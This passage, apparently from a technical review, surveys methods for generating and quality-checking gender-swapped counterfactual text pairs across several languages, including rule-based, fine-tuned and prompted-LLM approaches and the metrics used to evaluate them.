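| Hebrew, rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, learned model | 87.1% | 62.4% | 86.8% |

With precision and recall weighted equally, the learned model scores 82% for Spanish and 73% for Hebrew. The changes it makes are usually right, but it misses about a quarter of the necessary ones in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. A typical miss occurs in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer). The model may change "ingeniero" and leave "escritor" masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" don't have to agree and the tree doesn't show that both refer to the same person.

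These errors are too frequent to use the method's output as test pairs without a human check, but training on that output still reduced gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Plain word swapping, by contrast, can teach a model bad grammar. After training on swapped Spanish text, a model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than "El ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer).

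Newer text-editing models can learn to change word endings. *Enhancing Text Editing for Grammatical Error Correction* (Alhafni and Habash, 2025) describes a system that corrects Arabic grammar using labels that edit individual letters. The system learns these labels from examples. Dropping the rare ones cut their number from 6,170 to 683 but lowered the best score the system could theoretically reach only from 98.7 to 98.1. In Spanish, a label that replaces a word's last letter with *a* would work for "experto" and thousands of other adjectives.

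In *STAGEET*, Lou and Akef (2026) divide the same task into stages, handling agreement after spacing and spelling. Their system achieved an F0.5 score of 80.5 on one Arabic dataset, compared with 76.9 for GPT-4o. On another, the gap was only about one point. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither system was changing gender in these tests. A tagger for gender would also need training pairs in the language it edits.

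### Arabic, with a speaker and a listener

In Arabic, "I am glad to know you" has four versions, depending on the gender of the speaker and of the people addressed. A single word can also mark two genders. The word for "your prince" marks the prince's gender and, in its ending, the gender of the people addressed.

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) built a rewriter for this in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*. They used 80,326 sentences from subtitles, each with versions for all four combinations. A classifier first labels the gender of every word. If a label conflicts with the target, the system looks up alternatives in a table taken from the training data. For words missing from the table, it falls back on a program that applies Arabic word-formation rules, and then on a small neural network that spells out the new form. Finally, a language model picks the most plausible complete sentence.

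The system scored 88.4 on F0.5. In the development tests it scored 88.1, compared with 79.1 for the best model that rewrote the sentence in a single step. A program that returned every sentence unchanged would score 0 on F0.5 but 89 on BLEU.

Errors remained in 5.5% of the output sentences. This rate is low partly because 46% of the corpus contains no gendered words. If nearly all the errors fell in the other 54%, the rate there would be about 10%. Two thirds of the errors came from the classifier, even though it labelled 98.9% of words correctly. Errors were also more common when the target was feminine, with 448 when the speaker and listener were both female, compared with 268 when both were male.

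This rewriter is designed to address users in the correct gender, for instance by adapting machine translations. Google Translate's output matched the all-masculine references better than the all-feminine ones (13.6 vs. 11.0 BLEU), and rewriting raised the feminine score to 13.2. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) presents it as an online tool that highlights the speaker's and the listener's words in different colours. The rewriter is less useful for bias tests about a third person, such as Anna, because it changes only words that refer to the speaker or listener and never changes names.

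### Ukrainian job titles

Ukrainian nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs show gender. Making the doctor a woman in "Cherhovyi likar poinformuvav" (the doctor on duty reported) changes every word, giving "Cherhova likarka poinformuvala". Feminine job titles are also rare in existing text. Of the 1,982 titles in the sentences that Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025) used for *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, 83% were masculine and 3.8% feminine.

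The pipeline uses models that regenerate the whole sentence. GPT-4o-mini received 1,513 sentences, the gendered words to change and a few randomly chosen names. Sixteen native speakers reviewed the results, accepting 58.5%, correcting 37.6% and rejecting 3.9% as too complex or ambiguous. Typical mistakes were missing agreement, unnecessary name changes and feminine titles that do not exist.

This left 1,403 pairs, most of which Nahurna and Romanyshyn used to fine-tune Aya-101, an open multilingual model. They tested it on the rest:

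| Share that matched the reviewed version | Aya-101 | Aya-101 after fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 15% | 44% | 45% |
| Whole sentences, ignoring names | 22% | 64% | 62% |
| Job titles | 30% | 82% | 65% |

The row that ignores names is fairer, since any suitable name is acceptable. The comparison probably favours GPT-4o-mini, because the reviewed versions began as its output. Even so, the fine-tuned model performed about as well overall and much better on job titles. But it used the name Natalia for a quarter of the characters it changed to women, which could distort a test or a training set. Choosing names with a program would avoid this.

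### Rewriting into gender-neutral forms

Neutral rewriting removes gender instead of switching it. English has neutral replacements for many gendered words. Sun and colleagues give the example of replacing "fireman" with "firefighter". French has fewer easy replacements, so *GeNRe* (2025) uses collective nouns, such as "the army" for "the soldiers". The surrounding words must then agree with the collective noun's own grammatical gender.

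*IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model for English that scored 80% in a competition and came third out of nine. The score is an average of ratings for removing assumptions about gender, using neutral wording and preserving meaning and fluency, not the percentage of sentences the model got right. A language model gave the ratings, and human experts spot-checked them.

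Neutral rewriters can also change too much. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) therefore scores Polish texts both on their gender-inclusive forms and on their overall similarity to a reference. A model that paraphrases the rest of the text loses points on similarity.

### Swapping the gender in two novels

In English, a carefully maintained word list can make most of the gender swaps on its own. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) describes swapping every character's gender in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby* while leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

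Her list contains over 930 mappings, with separate entries for plurals and possessives such as "women's". The program changes each word at most once, so "man" cannot become "woman" and then "man" again. It preserves spacing, punctuation and capital letters. Some mappings depend on capitals, so "Count" becomes "Countess" but "count" does not change. Others work in only one direction, so "mayoress" becomes "mayor" but "mayor" does not change.

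A language model is used only to choose between "him" and "his" or between "her" and "hers". The program marks each place where the choice arises, and the model returns only a list of pronouns. The program inserts them and checks that each is one of the two permitted options, so the model cannot change anything else.

People still choose the names and proofread the result. Draelos picked similar-sounding names where possible, such as David for Daisy. She estimates that naming the characters takes four hours per book and proofreading takes six, compared with 48 to 122 hours to swap the words by hand, assuming a speed of 1,000 words an hour.

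| | *Pride and Prejudice* | *The Great Gatsby* |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 122,264 | 48,661 |
| Gendered words | 14,257 (11.7%) | 4,152 (8.5%) |
| Sentences | 7,104 | 3,407 |
| Pronoun errors the program detected | 0 | 4 |
| Sentences edited by hand | about 15 | about 38 |
| Proofreading | Long excerpts | The whole book |

Draelos gives an error rate of 1% for *Gatsby*, but she divides the 42 affected sentences by 4,152, the number of gendered words. Dividing by the 3,407 sentences gives 1.2%. The rate for *Pride and Prejudice* is 0.2%, but Draelos proofread only excerpts of that book, so she probably missed some errors.

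Not all of the 42 were mistakes by the program. In one passage, Draelos moved shaving lather from a man's cheekbone to the woman's ankle. The automatic check also misses some real errors. "Daisy put her arm through his" became "David put his arm through her". The last word should have been "hers", but the check also permits "her".

The program leaves unlisted words alone, but it can change a genderless use of a listed word, although Draelos says it cannot change genderless words. For example, it always changes "buck" to "doe", even when "buck" means a dollar. The list also turns "petticoat" into "trousers" and, like FairFlow's dictionary, "beautiful" into "handsome". These changes suit a novel, but anyone making pairs for a bias test should remove such entries. The code is private, so another team would have to compile its own list.

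Draelos chose this method because language models had made mistakes when she asked them to swap the words directly. In July 2026 she gave ChatGPT the opening of *Gatsby* and told it to change only the gendered words. One sentence mentions the narrator's dog and "a Finnish woman, who made my bed and cooked breakfast". ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's. Draelos attributes this to a stereotype about who cooks breakfast. She may be right, but a single failed prompt cannot confirm the cause or show how often models make such mistakes. She mentions other failures, such as inconsistent names, but does not count them.

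Draelos also argues that comparing a model's output with the original would be little help to a proofreader, because the errors would be buried among thousands of correct changes. But a program could use her list to hide the correct changes. It could also flag listed words that have not changed, which would have caught the error with the Finnish woman.

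## Prompting a large language model to rewrite gender

A large language model can rewrite the gender in a text from a plain-language instruction, without training pairs, blanks or a word list. Draelos's prompt was only one sentence, so it left ChatGPT to determine which words were gendered and how to handle names. Researchers who generate pairs in bulk use longer prompts that specify these details.

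In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to change the gender of patients in medical questions and case descriptions, to see whether models' advice would change. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to change gender in 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

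### The parts of a prompt

| Part | Medical texts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Whose gender changes | Everyone's | The narrator's and the other party's, each with its own target |
| Which words count | Pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", tags such as "28F", nouns such as "mother" | Pronouns and relationship words such as "daughter" |
| What must stay | All other medical content, exactly as written | Everyone else's gender, with as few changes as possible |
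| Examples | A hip-replacement patient who changes from a man to a woman | Two difficult cases |
| Way to decline | None in the prompt, but a keyword filter runs first | Return "shift not logical" and nothing else |

The medical prompt is meant to change the patient's gender, but it covers every masculine and feminine word. A woman who mentions her husband becomes a man who mentions his wife, and if the patient's mother has heart disease, she becomes a father with heart disease. This changes the family history, which matters because doctors use different age limits for mothers and fathers when judging whether a parent's heart disease came early.

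Sharma and colleagues instead specify the genders of two people, the narrator and the person the narrator is in conflict with. They send each post to GPT-4o four times, once for each combination of genders. One combination matches the original post, but GPT-4o rewrites that version too. If GPT-4o also tidies up the prose, it probably does so in all four versions, so the tidying is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of gender. Gourabathina and colleagues lack this protection because they compare a rewritten text with an untouched original. They could easily add it by having the model rewrite the original into the gender it already has.

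The list of gendered words has to suit the texts. Patients on Reddit write "28F" for a 28-year-old woman, and hospital records may have a separate field for gender, so Gourabathina and colleagues adapt the wording for each source. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses a much looser prompt. The model must write a sentence in the "tone" of the target gender, using few gendered terms but preferring job titles and pronouns of that gender. A model could do this by making a sentence gentler or more forceful, and a gender counterfactual has to avoid such changes.

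Neither the medical prompt nor the Reddit prompt has a rule for first names. This matters little for texts that mostly omit names, but a prompt for rewriting biographies needs such a rule. Supplying the new name is safest. *EQUITRIAGE* draws patients' names from lists matched for gender and race, so no model can default to the same name each time.

Here is how the parts could fit together for the sentence about Anna and her brother. The prompt is an illustration, not a tested one:

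```text
Rewrite the text so that Anna is a man called Adam.

Change only Anna's name and the pronouns, titles, family words
and other gendered nouns that refer to Anna.

Keep everything else exactly as it is, including mistakes,
occupations, adjectives and the gender of every other person.

Example: Maria becomes a man called Mark.
Before: Maria, a nurse, asked her sister to lend her a pen.
After: Mark, a nurse, asked his sister to lend him a pen.

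If the result would not make sense, return only NO VALID SWAP.
Otherwise return only the rewritten text.

Text: Anna said she had left her keys with her brother.
```

Besides showing the format, the example includes a second person who stays a woman, a job that stays the same despite the gender stereotype, and "her" as both a possessive and an object pronoun.

Swapping the gender in a text can change its meaning even when everything else stays the same. One of the medical questions describes a 19-year-old woman with a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per decilitre. The normal range is higher for men, so the same level indicates more serious anaemia in the swapped version. No instruction about wording can prevent this, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the pair is still usable.

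### Partners and pregnancies

Changing one person's gender sometimes requires other changes. Under Sharma and colleagues' rule for partners, a male narrator with a wife becomes a female narrator with a husband. The rule doesn't apply when the partner is the other party in the conflict, because that person already has a target gender. Two of the four versions of a quarrel between spouses are therefore about a same-sex couple, which may itself affect a model's verdict, as with Queen Victoria and Prince Albert.

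The prompt also has a rule for pregnancy. If the swap would make a man pregnant, GPT-4o must move the pregnancy, and every symptom and remark that goes with it, to the woman in the relationship. In the prompt's example, a man writes that his pregnant wife complained of exhaustion and his sister told her to stop. When the narrator becomes a woman and the sister a brother, the new text begins "I said I was feeling exhausted from the pregnancy", and the brother rebukes the narrator.

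The story is consistent again, but the narrator is now the person under attack instead of a bystander. Readers might well judge a pregnant narrator more kindly than the husband of a pregnant woman, whatever they think of women in general. A consistent story is probably enough for training data, but it would be safer to leave such posts out of a test.

### Giving the model a way to decline

Some texts have no sensible counterfactual, and a model that has to return something will return nonsense. Sharma and colleagues let GPT-4o return "shift not logical" instead, but only when the swap would make the story completely contradictory or ruin a conflict that depends on a particular gender. A program can easily search for this phrase. All 11,270 posts in their final set have all four versions, so any post that GPT-4o marked this way must have been removed earlier. The results therefore apply only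 to conflicts that still make sense after a change of gender.

Gourabathina and colleagues first screen the texts with a program that excludes any case containing a word from six categories, such as pregnancy, sex-specific cancers and hormones. This leaves 166 of 195 posts from a medical forum and only 59 of 100 cancer cases. A keyword filter takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. The list includes "thyroid", though both sexes have one, and "period", which also occurs in "over a period of weeks". It also omits "Pap smear", so the filter would keep a case that mentions this test for cervical cancer but none of the listed words.

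A third option is to check the copies after generating them. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) had one of Google's PaLM models rewrite texts to mention other identities, reasoning step by step before each change. Gemini 1.5 Pro then corrected mistakes and flagged copies that made no sense in context. One flagged copy turned a question about finding a cool LGBTQ+ bar into one about finding a cool straight bar, which could sound exclusionary, so the correct safety label might have changed.

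After reviewing the flagged texts by hand, Sturman and colleagues removed only 43 of about 16,000. This small number doesn't show that the check was accurate, since a model can miss bad copies. But a check after rewriting can catch problems that only appear in the new text, such as the implication of "straight bar". The three approaches are easy to combine, and the keyword filter can be fairly short if a model also checks for problems.

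### An early comparison with other methods

In 2022, Fryer and colleagues compared prompting with deletion, substitution and Polyjuice as ways to remove a reference to a group. None of the groups was simply women or men. For comments about Islam, they instructed the model to "make this not about Muslims". Deletion removed every word on a list of related terms, and substitution replaced the terms with Christian ones, such as "church" for "mosque".

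The prompted model was LaMDA, a conversational model from Google with 137 billion parameters. It received seven examples of unrelated rewriting tasks, such as making a sentence scarier or moving a scene to a circus, followed by the comment and the instruction. It then produced up to 16 candidates, which a program handled as follows:

1. Discard obvious failures, such as exact copies of the comment or repeated parts of the prompt.
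2. Keep candidates that score above 0.5 on both BLEU (wording) and BERTScore (meaning).
3. Discard those that still refer to the group, according to a classifier.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average of the two similarity scores. If none is left, start again, up to five times.

The program chose among Polyjuice's candidates in the same way. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced each one. A good copy had to be fluent, free of the reference, similar in meaning and entitled to the same toxicity label. These are the results for 200 comments that mention Islam:

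| Method | Copies rated | Good copies | Good copies under a stricter limit on changes in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 200 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 200 | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Prompted model | 191 | 62.3% | 39.3% |

The percentages leave out comments for which a method returned nothing. Counting those as failures lowers the prompted model's percentage to 59.5% and Polyjuice's to 8.5%.

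One commenter complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". Deleting these terms left three empty pairs of quotation marks. Polyjuice kept "islam", turned "Muslim" into "islandic" and replaced "Shocking" with "Waving". Substitution and the prompted model both produced workable counterfactuals by inserting Christian terms.

The stricter column is more relevant to gender pairs, which must differ only in gender. More than a third of the prompted model's good copies fail by this stricter standard. LaMDA tended to change other parts of the text, for example by replacing the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. Fryer and colleagues wanted variety, so they counted this as a success.

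Substitution was no longer ahead on other topics. The table shows the share of good copies and their average change in toxicity score. The scores come from Perspective API, a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a comment toxic.

| Reference removed | Prompted model: good copies | Substitution: good copies | Prompted model: toxicity | Substitution: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
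| Islam | 58.5% | 80.0% | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Judaism | 50.5% | 50.0% | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Sexual orientation | 48.5% | 50.0% | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Transgender identity | 36.4% | 35.0% | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The substitution results cover only 20 comments per topic, so small gaps aren't meaningful. Both methods did worst on transgender references, mainly because the reference often remained in the text. Fryer and colleagues explain that people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless the subject is transgender athletes, so replacing the word doesn't change the subject. This is less of a problem for "woman" and "man", which are both everyday words. The 36.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a prompt can turn a woman into a man.

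Many of the failures came from choosing the wrong candidate. Across the four topics, people rejected the top-ranked copy for 200 comments, but one of the researchers found a usable lower-ranked candidate for 105 of them. Using these would have raised the overall success rate from 48% to 75%. The ranking may be part of the cause, because it favours similarity to the original, and a copy that keeps part of the reference is more similar than one that removes it. With gender pairs, a program could first discard candidates in which the target person has the wrong pronouns, then pick the remaining one with the fewest changes.

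Fryer and colleagues also tried seven examples about transgender identity instead of the unrelated ones. The last two were about beauty pageants and a weightlifter from New Zealand. LaMDA's candidates for 100 comments then contained 31 mentions of weightlifters, 22 of New Zealand and five of beauty queens or pageants. With the unrelated examples, there were none. Newer models probably copy less from their examples, but a quick search of the output for distinctive words from the prompt, such as "pen" in the prompt for Anna, would show whether it happens.

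On the full set of comments about Islam, the average toxicity score fell by 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after prompting and 0.17 after deletion, but a larger drop doesn't mean a better copy. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats any mention of religion as somewhat toxic. Substitution replaces Muslims with Christians, so the comment still mentions religion, while after deletion it may not. Each average also covers only the comments on which that method succeeded, so the three figures come from different sets of texts.

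A tester can compare a woman with a man or with a person of unstated gender, and Gourabathina and colleagues do both. For the neutral version, they prompt a large language model to replace "66-year-old male" with "66-year-old patient", shorten "28F" to "28" and change "he has" to "they have".

### Typical failures

Even capable models can mishandle names. Tokpo and Calders found in 2024 that ChatGPT-4 skipped some names, especially those of public figures, and occasionally produced incoherent text. They expect clearer instructions and a few examples to help, but note that keeping a famous name can be an advantage where facts matter. The worst outcome is a text that combines the old name with new pronouns. A prompt can prevent this by specifying whether to rename famous people or decline to rewrite the text.

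ChatGPT-4 kept a person's name consistent where a word list did not. The beauty queen's biography from the FairFlow tests spells her name both "Christina" and "Kristina", and the list replaced these with two different names, Joe and Gilbert. ChatGPT-4 used "Christian" throughout. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Meta, also used one name, but it reworded the text needlessly and changed the title "Miss Earth" to "Mister Hero". Both models changed "beautiful" to "handsome", so a prompt for generating bias-test pairs has to state that adjectives stay the same.

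A rewrite can easily lose the narrator's gender because "I" doesn't indicate gender. Sharma and colleagues checked 50 rewrites by GPT-4o and found that the other party always had the intended gender, but the narrator had it in only 92% of them. In many posts, a tag such as "(28F)" or a mention of a husband may be the only clue to the narrator's gender, so a single mistake can remove it.

Models also add gender where the text leaves it unstated. In *ProText* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote passages in April 2025 to make them more journalistic or more humorous. When a passage had explicit pronouns, the models gave people the wrong gender less than 5% of the time. But they also added "he" or "she" for people whose gender the passage left open, and their choices followed stereotypes. Neither instruction mentioned gender, so the results don't show how often this happens during a gender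 swap. They do suggest a risk for background characters. In a text about Anna, for example, a model could call a surgeon of unstated gender "he".

Matton and colleagues point out that rewording can also be uneven, since one gender may need only a small, natural substitution while another needs a longer or clumsier rewrite. To address this, they have a language model estimate how probable each version of a text is. If versions with the same gender are consistently far more probable across texts, the editor may be causing the difference, although the estimates could also reflect the language model's own associations.

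Most of this evidence concerns GPT-4o or older models. Draelos's test of ChatGPT in July 2026 is more recent, but she describes only one passage in detail. She also found missed words for clothing in undated experiments. No published test appears to measure how often the leading models of late 2026 make these mistakes. Those models probably make fewer, but a team planning to generate thousands of pairs should first try its prompt on a small set of difficult texts, including some with several people, a famous name or a pregnancy.

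### Adding context on purpose

For training data, some rewording may be useful. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, start from a drawback of ordinary word swapping: the swapped sentences are unlike the text a model originally learned from, and training on them can make it worse at language. Their method, Context-CDA, has a large model write fuller sentences and a small model filter them:

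1. A word list swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context.
3. The small model that will train on the data, such as BERT or GPT-2, scores how uncertain it is about each new sentence.
4. A program discards the 30% with the highest uncertainty, and the small model trains on the rest.

The measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy, which concerns meanings rather than exact words. A language model produces several rephrasings of the sentence x. Two rephrasings belong to the same group if each logically implies the other, and the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members. With K groups C₁ to C_K, the score is

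SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1 and the score is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, the score is about 0.69.

Parihar and colleagues also tried discarding 20% and 40%. Discarding 20% left too many confusing sentences, and they suspect that discarding 40% removed useful variety. They chose 30% as the best compromise, although one measure of bias in BERT suggested that the percentage needed further tuning.

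The added context seems to protect the small model's language ability. On a test of how often a model ranks a meaningful word above a meaningless one, BERT scored 79.9 before training, 68.4 after ordinary CDA and 78.7 after Context-CDA.

The filter selects sentences that are clear to the small model, whether or not they are correct. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to add context to "Adam is a nurse", it must invent details about Adam, and these may be stereotypically masculine. The resulting sentence can still pass the filter if it is clear. Like a strict version of Polyjuice's fluency filter, this filter might also remove more of the sentences that go against stereotypes. Counting which occupations remain for each gender would show whether it does. In either case, the added details make these sentences unsuitable as test pairs.

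## Checking the quality of generated pairs

A model can generate far more copies than people can read, so programs have to do most of the checking and people read a sample. Simple checks come first. A program can discard copies that are identical to the original, and copies that are much shorter, as *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) does. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* reports that language models often truncate or summarise longer texts when editing them, even when the texts are well within the models' input limit.

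Published "validity" scores usually don't measure whether a gender pair is valid. *iFlip* (2026), for example, defines validity as the share of copies that change a classifier's output, but a gender pair can be valid whether or not the output changes.

### Did the gender change for the right person?

The strictest automatic test uses the coreference chain, which is the set of words in the original that refer to the chosen person. One program finds the chain. Another checks that each gendered word in it has the right counterpart in the copy, and that gendered words outside it are unchanged. A copy passes only if every word is right, because averaging over words hides failures. When several of Qian and colleagues' workers rewrote the same text, 95% of the words matched the majority's choice, but only 74% of the complete rewrites did.

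The coreference software is the weak point in this check. Lu and colleagues found that such systems link "doctor" more readily to "he" than to "she", so a checker may fail to connect "she" with the doctor in a good copy. Finding the coreference chain in the original and transferring it to the copy by word position avoids some of these errors, since a minimal edit rarely moves words.

Transfer accuracy is a cruder test. Tokpo and Calders fine-tuned BERT to recognise the gender of a text and scored each copy x′ as

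1 − P(g | x′)

where g is the gender of the original. They also scored the unaltered originals, which should get 0% because nothing in them has changed:

| Text | Biographies | Online comments | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 0.04% | 15.96% | 36.14% |
| Word list | 98.60% | 79.00% | 75.10% |
| FairFlow | 98.51% | 70.74% | 76.51% |

The classifier works on biographies, but on cases from the European Court of Human Rights the originals already score nearly half as high as FairFlow's copies. Only the applicant's gender counts, but court cases probably also mention police officers, relatives and other people.

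A perfect swap that simply mirrored the original would score about 64% on the court cases, but the word list and FairFlow both score higher. Either the classifier recognises one gender better than the other, or the copies contain stronger gender signals than the originals. Either way, FairFlow's score of 76.5% is not the share of court cases it swapped correctly. A tester can improve the measure by using only texts whose original gender the classifier recognises with high confidence, but a single stray "her" will still go undetected.

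Even after Fryer and colleagues filtered the copies with a classifier, using a cut-off of 0.5, human raters found references to Islam in 29% of those from the prompted model and 85% of those from Polyjuice. The raters also found references to transgender identity in 56% of those from the prompted model. Fryer and colleagues suggest tuning the cut-off, but this can't help with references that the classifier doesn't recognise.

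Filtering and scoring copies with similar classifiers is also unwise, because the score will be too high if both miss the same mistakes. Tokpo and Calders, for example, used a BERT classifier to remove bad training copies and a BERT model to measure transfer accuracy.

### Did anything else change?

Edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one text into the other, tends to grow with the length of the text. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* therefore divides it by the length of the longer text and reports a percentage. McAleese and Keane subtract the normalised distance from 1 to get a similarity score.

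BLEU measures shared word sequences:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the copy that also occur in the original, and B lowers the score of copies that are too short. Both measures work badly when gendered words are frequent, as in these copies of "Anna said she had left her keys with her brother":

| Copy | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Anna said she had left her keys with her brother | 0% | 1.00 |
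| Adam said she had left her keys with her brother | 10% | 0.88 |
| Adam said he had found his keys with her brother | 40% | 0.29 |
| Adam said he had left his keys with his brother | 40% | 0.13 |

Only the last copy is correct, and it has the lowest BLEU score. It shares no three-word sequence with the original, so its score would be zero without smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small numbers. Fryer and colleagues required a BLEU score above 0.5, which would reject the correct copy and accept the one that changes only the name. They chose the cut-off as a compromise for comments of 10 to 45 words, many of which refer to a group only once or twice.

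BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. It matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, using embeddings that depend on context. Averaging over the words of the copy gives precision P, averaging over the words of the original gives recall R, and the combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Fryer and colleagues used F1, again with a cut-off of 0.5, because recall alone would hardly penalise a copy that repeats the original and adds a detail. BERTScore can miss a changed fact when the new one has a similar meaning, as with "bachelor's degree" and "master's degree". The similarity measure in *iFlip*, which compares one embedding per text, probably has the same problem.

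Gender pairs allow a more exact test. A program replaces the chosen person's name and gendered words with a placeholder in both texts, then requires

edit distance(mask(x), mask(x′)) = 0

Any remaining difference is either an extra edit or a gendered word missing from the list. The program also has to allow for changes in verb agreement when the target is "they". The masked comparison can't detect a wrong word behind a placeholder, such as "her" for "his", but the coreference check can.

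People can review the remaining differences by type instead of reading every text. Qian and colleagues did something similar to find offensive rewrites. They first tried a toxicity classifier, but it mostly flagged harmless passages, such as one in which someone takes off a hood to reveal a bloody face. They then reviewed the changed phrases by hand and removed 43 examples.

### Is the text fluent and consistent?

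The usual automatic measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where the probabilities come from a language model, often GPT-2. The value depends on the subject and style of the text, so it is more informative to divide the copy's perplexity by the original's.

Averaging makes perplexity insensitive to isolated mistakes. If one token in a 100-token text is a thousand times less probable than the right one, perplexity rises by only about 7%. In the FairFlow tests, the word list raised the average perplexity of biographies by only 6%, from 41.0 to 43.5, even though it sometimes replaced "bachelor" with "spinster" in "bachelor of science". The largest drop in probability at any one token would be a better warning sign. To summarize scores over many texts, McAleese and Keane use the median, which a few garbled copies can't distort.

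A lower score isn't always better. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* reports that biographies became more predictable after passing through its encoder and decoder with no change of gender, apparently because the process simplified them. A copy that is much more predictable than its original is therefore worth checking.

Perplexity is a poor measure of consistency. "Adam is the eldest of four sisters" is grammatical and fluent but contradicts itself. Fryer and colleagues gave their raters a similar example, in which Christians want to impose sharia law. Checking for contradictions requires a person or a language model given specific instructions.

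### Fluency filters and stereotypes

A strict fluency filter may remove sentences that go against stereotypes, such as "Adam is a nurse", which are the ones most needed.

Suppose a collection contains 900 biographies of female nurses and 100 of male nurses. Swapping produces 900 copies about men and 100 about women. If the filter rejects 20% of the copies about men and 5% of those about women, the collection ends up with 820 men and 995 women instead of 1,000 of each. In a bias test, the same filter would remove many of the pairs most likely to reveal a stereotype.

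To detect this, a tester can compare the rejection rate for swaps from women to men with the rate for swaps from men to women. The tester needs to do this separately for each occupation, or at least for mostly female and mostly male occupations. Otherwise a high rejection rate for male nurses could cancel out a high rate for female engineers. With 500 copies in each group, the difference between rejection rates of 8% and 12% is roughly the smallest that is unlikely to be due to chance.

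Unequal rejection rates may come from the filter or from a generator that makes more mistakes in one direction. Reading some of the rejected copies will show which. If most of them are good, the tester can set a separate threshold for each group or drop the filter and rely on the masked comparison.

### Is the correct label the same?

An automatic test runs both texts through a classifier and flags the pair if the predicted labels differ. The classifier must not be the system under test, because discarding every pair whose predicted label changes would leave no bias to find. A separate classifier can cause a milder version of the same problem. If both it and the tested system rate angry reviews as more negative when women write them, the check will remove the pairs that show this bias. Having people label each text without seeing the other half of the pair is safer. Two people can disagree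 even about identical texts, so they should also label a few unaltered texts in the same way for comparison.

In the published checks, a generated copy seldom needs a different label from its original. Fryer and colleagues' raters thought the label should stay the same for at least 96% of the copies from every method except Polyjuice, for which the figure was 89%. Fryer and colleagues excluded toxic originals because removing a slur can make a comment harmless, so these figures don't apply to abusive texts.

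In Qian and colleagues' study, one expert relabelled 125 machine-rewritten texts from five tasks and agreed with the original label for 116. All nine disagreements were in two tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Many of these labels were questionable before the rewrite, so a label check should cover the original texts too. In one case, a sentence about books that John Forster left to a museum was labelled as answering a question about Alexander Dyce's bequest, and the rewriter had only changed "John" to "Jay".

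Qian and colleagues also describe a case where rewriting would change the label. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but if "aunt" is changed to "uncle", the two sentences become identical and the first does imply the second. A program can flag any pair in which two different expressions in the original become the same in the rewrite.

### Does the swapped text make sense?

Keyword lists can find pregnancies, prostate disease and other conditions tied to sex, but they ignore context. For historical figures, Qian and colleagues suggest entity linking, which connects a name in a text to an entry in a database of known people. With either method, a single match is enough to flag the pair for human review. Entity linking can confuse a nurse called Victoria with the queen, and neither method detects a sentence such as "Anna was the only woman on the building site". The rewritten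 version, "Adam was the only man on the building site", is possible but describes a very different workplace. Searching for "first" or "only" before a gendered noun would find many such sentences.

Whether a counterfactual is sensible depends on its purpose. Qian and colleagues' workers changed gendered words but left references to the body alone, and the dataset includes the results because transgender people exist. A text about a pregnant man can be a valid counterfactual in training data. In a medical audit, the same text would change the clinical picture, so it would be better to exclude it. A team should agree on these rules before rating starts, because raters may otherwise apply different ones.

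### Rating pairs by hand

Fryer and colleagues' raters answered four questions about each copy:

| Question | Possible answers | Required for a good copy |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fluent and consistent? | Yes, no, unsure | Yes |
| Does it refer to the group? | Explicitly, implicitly, not at all | Not at all |
| Should it have the same label as the original? | Yes, no, unsure | Yes |
| How similar is it in meaning and format? | 0 to 4 | At least 2 |

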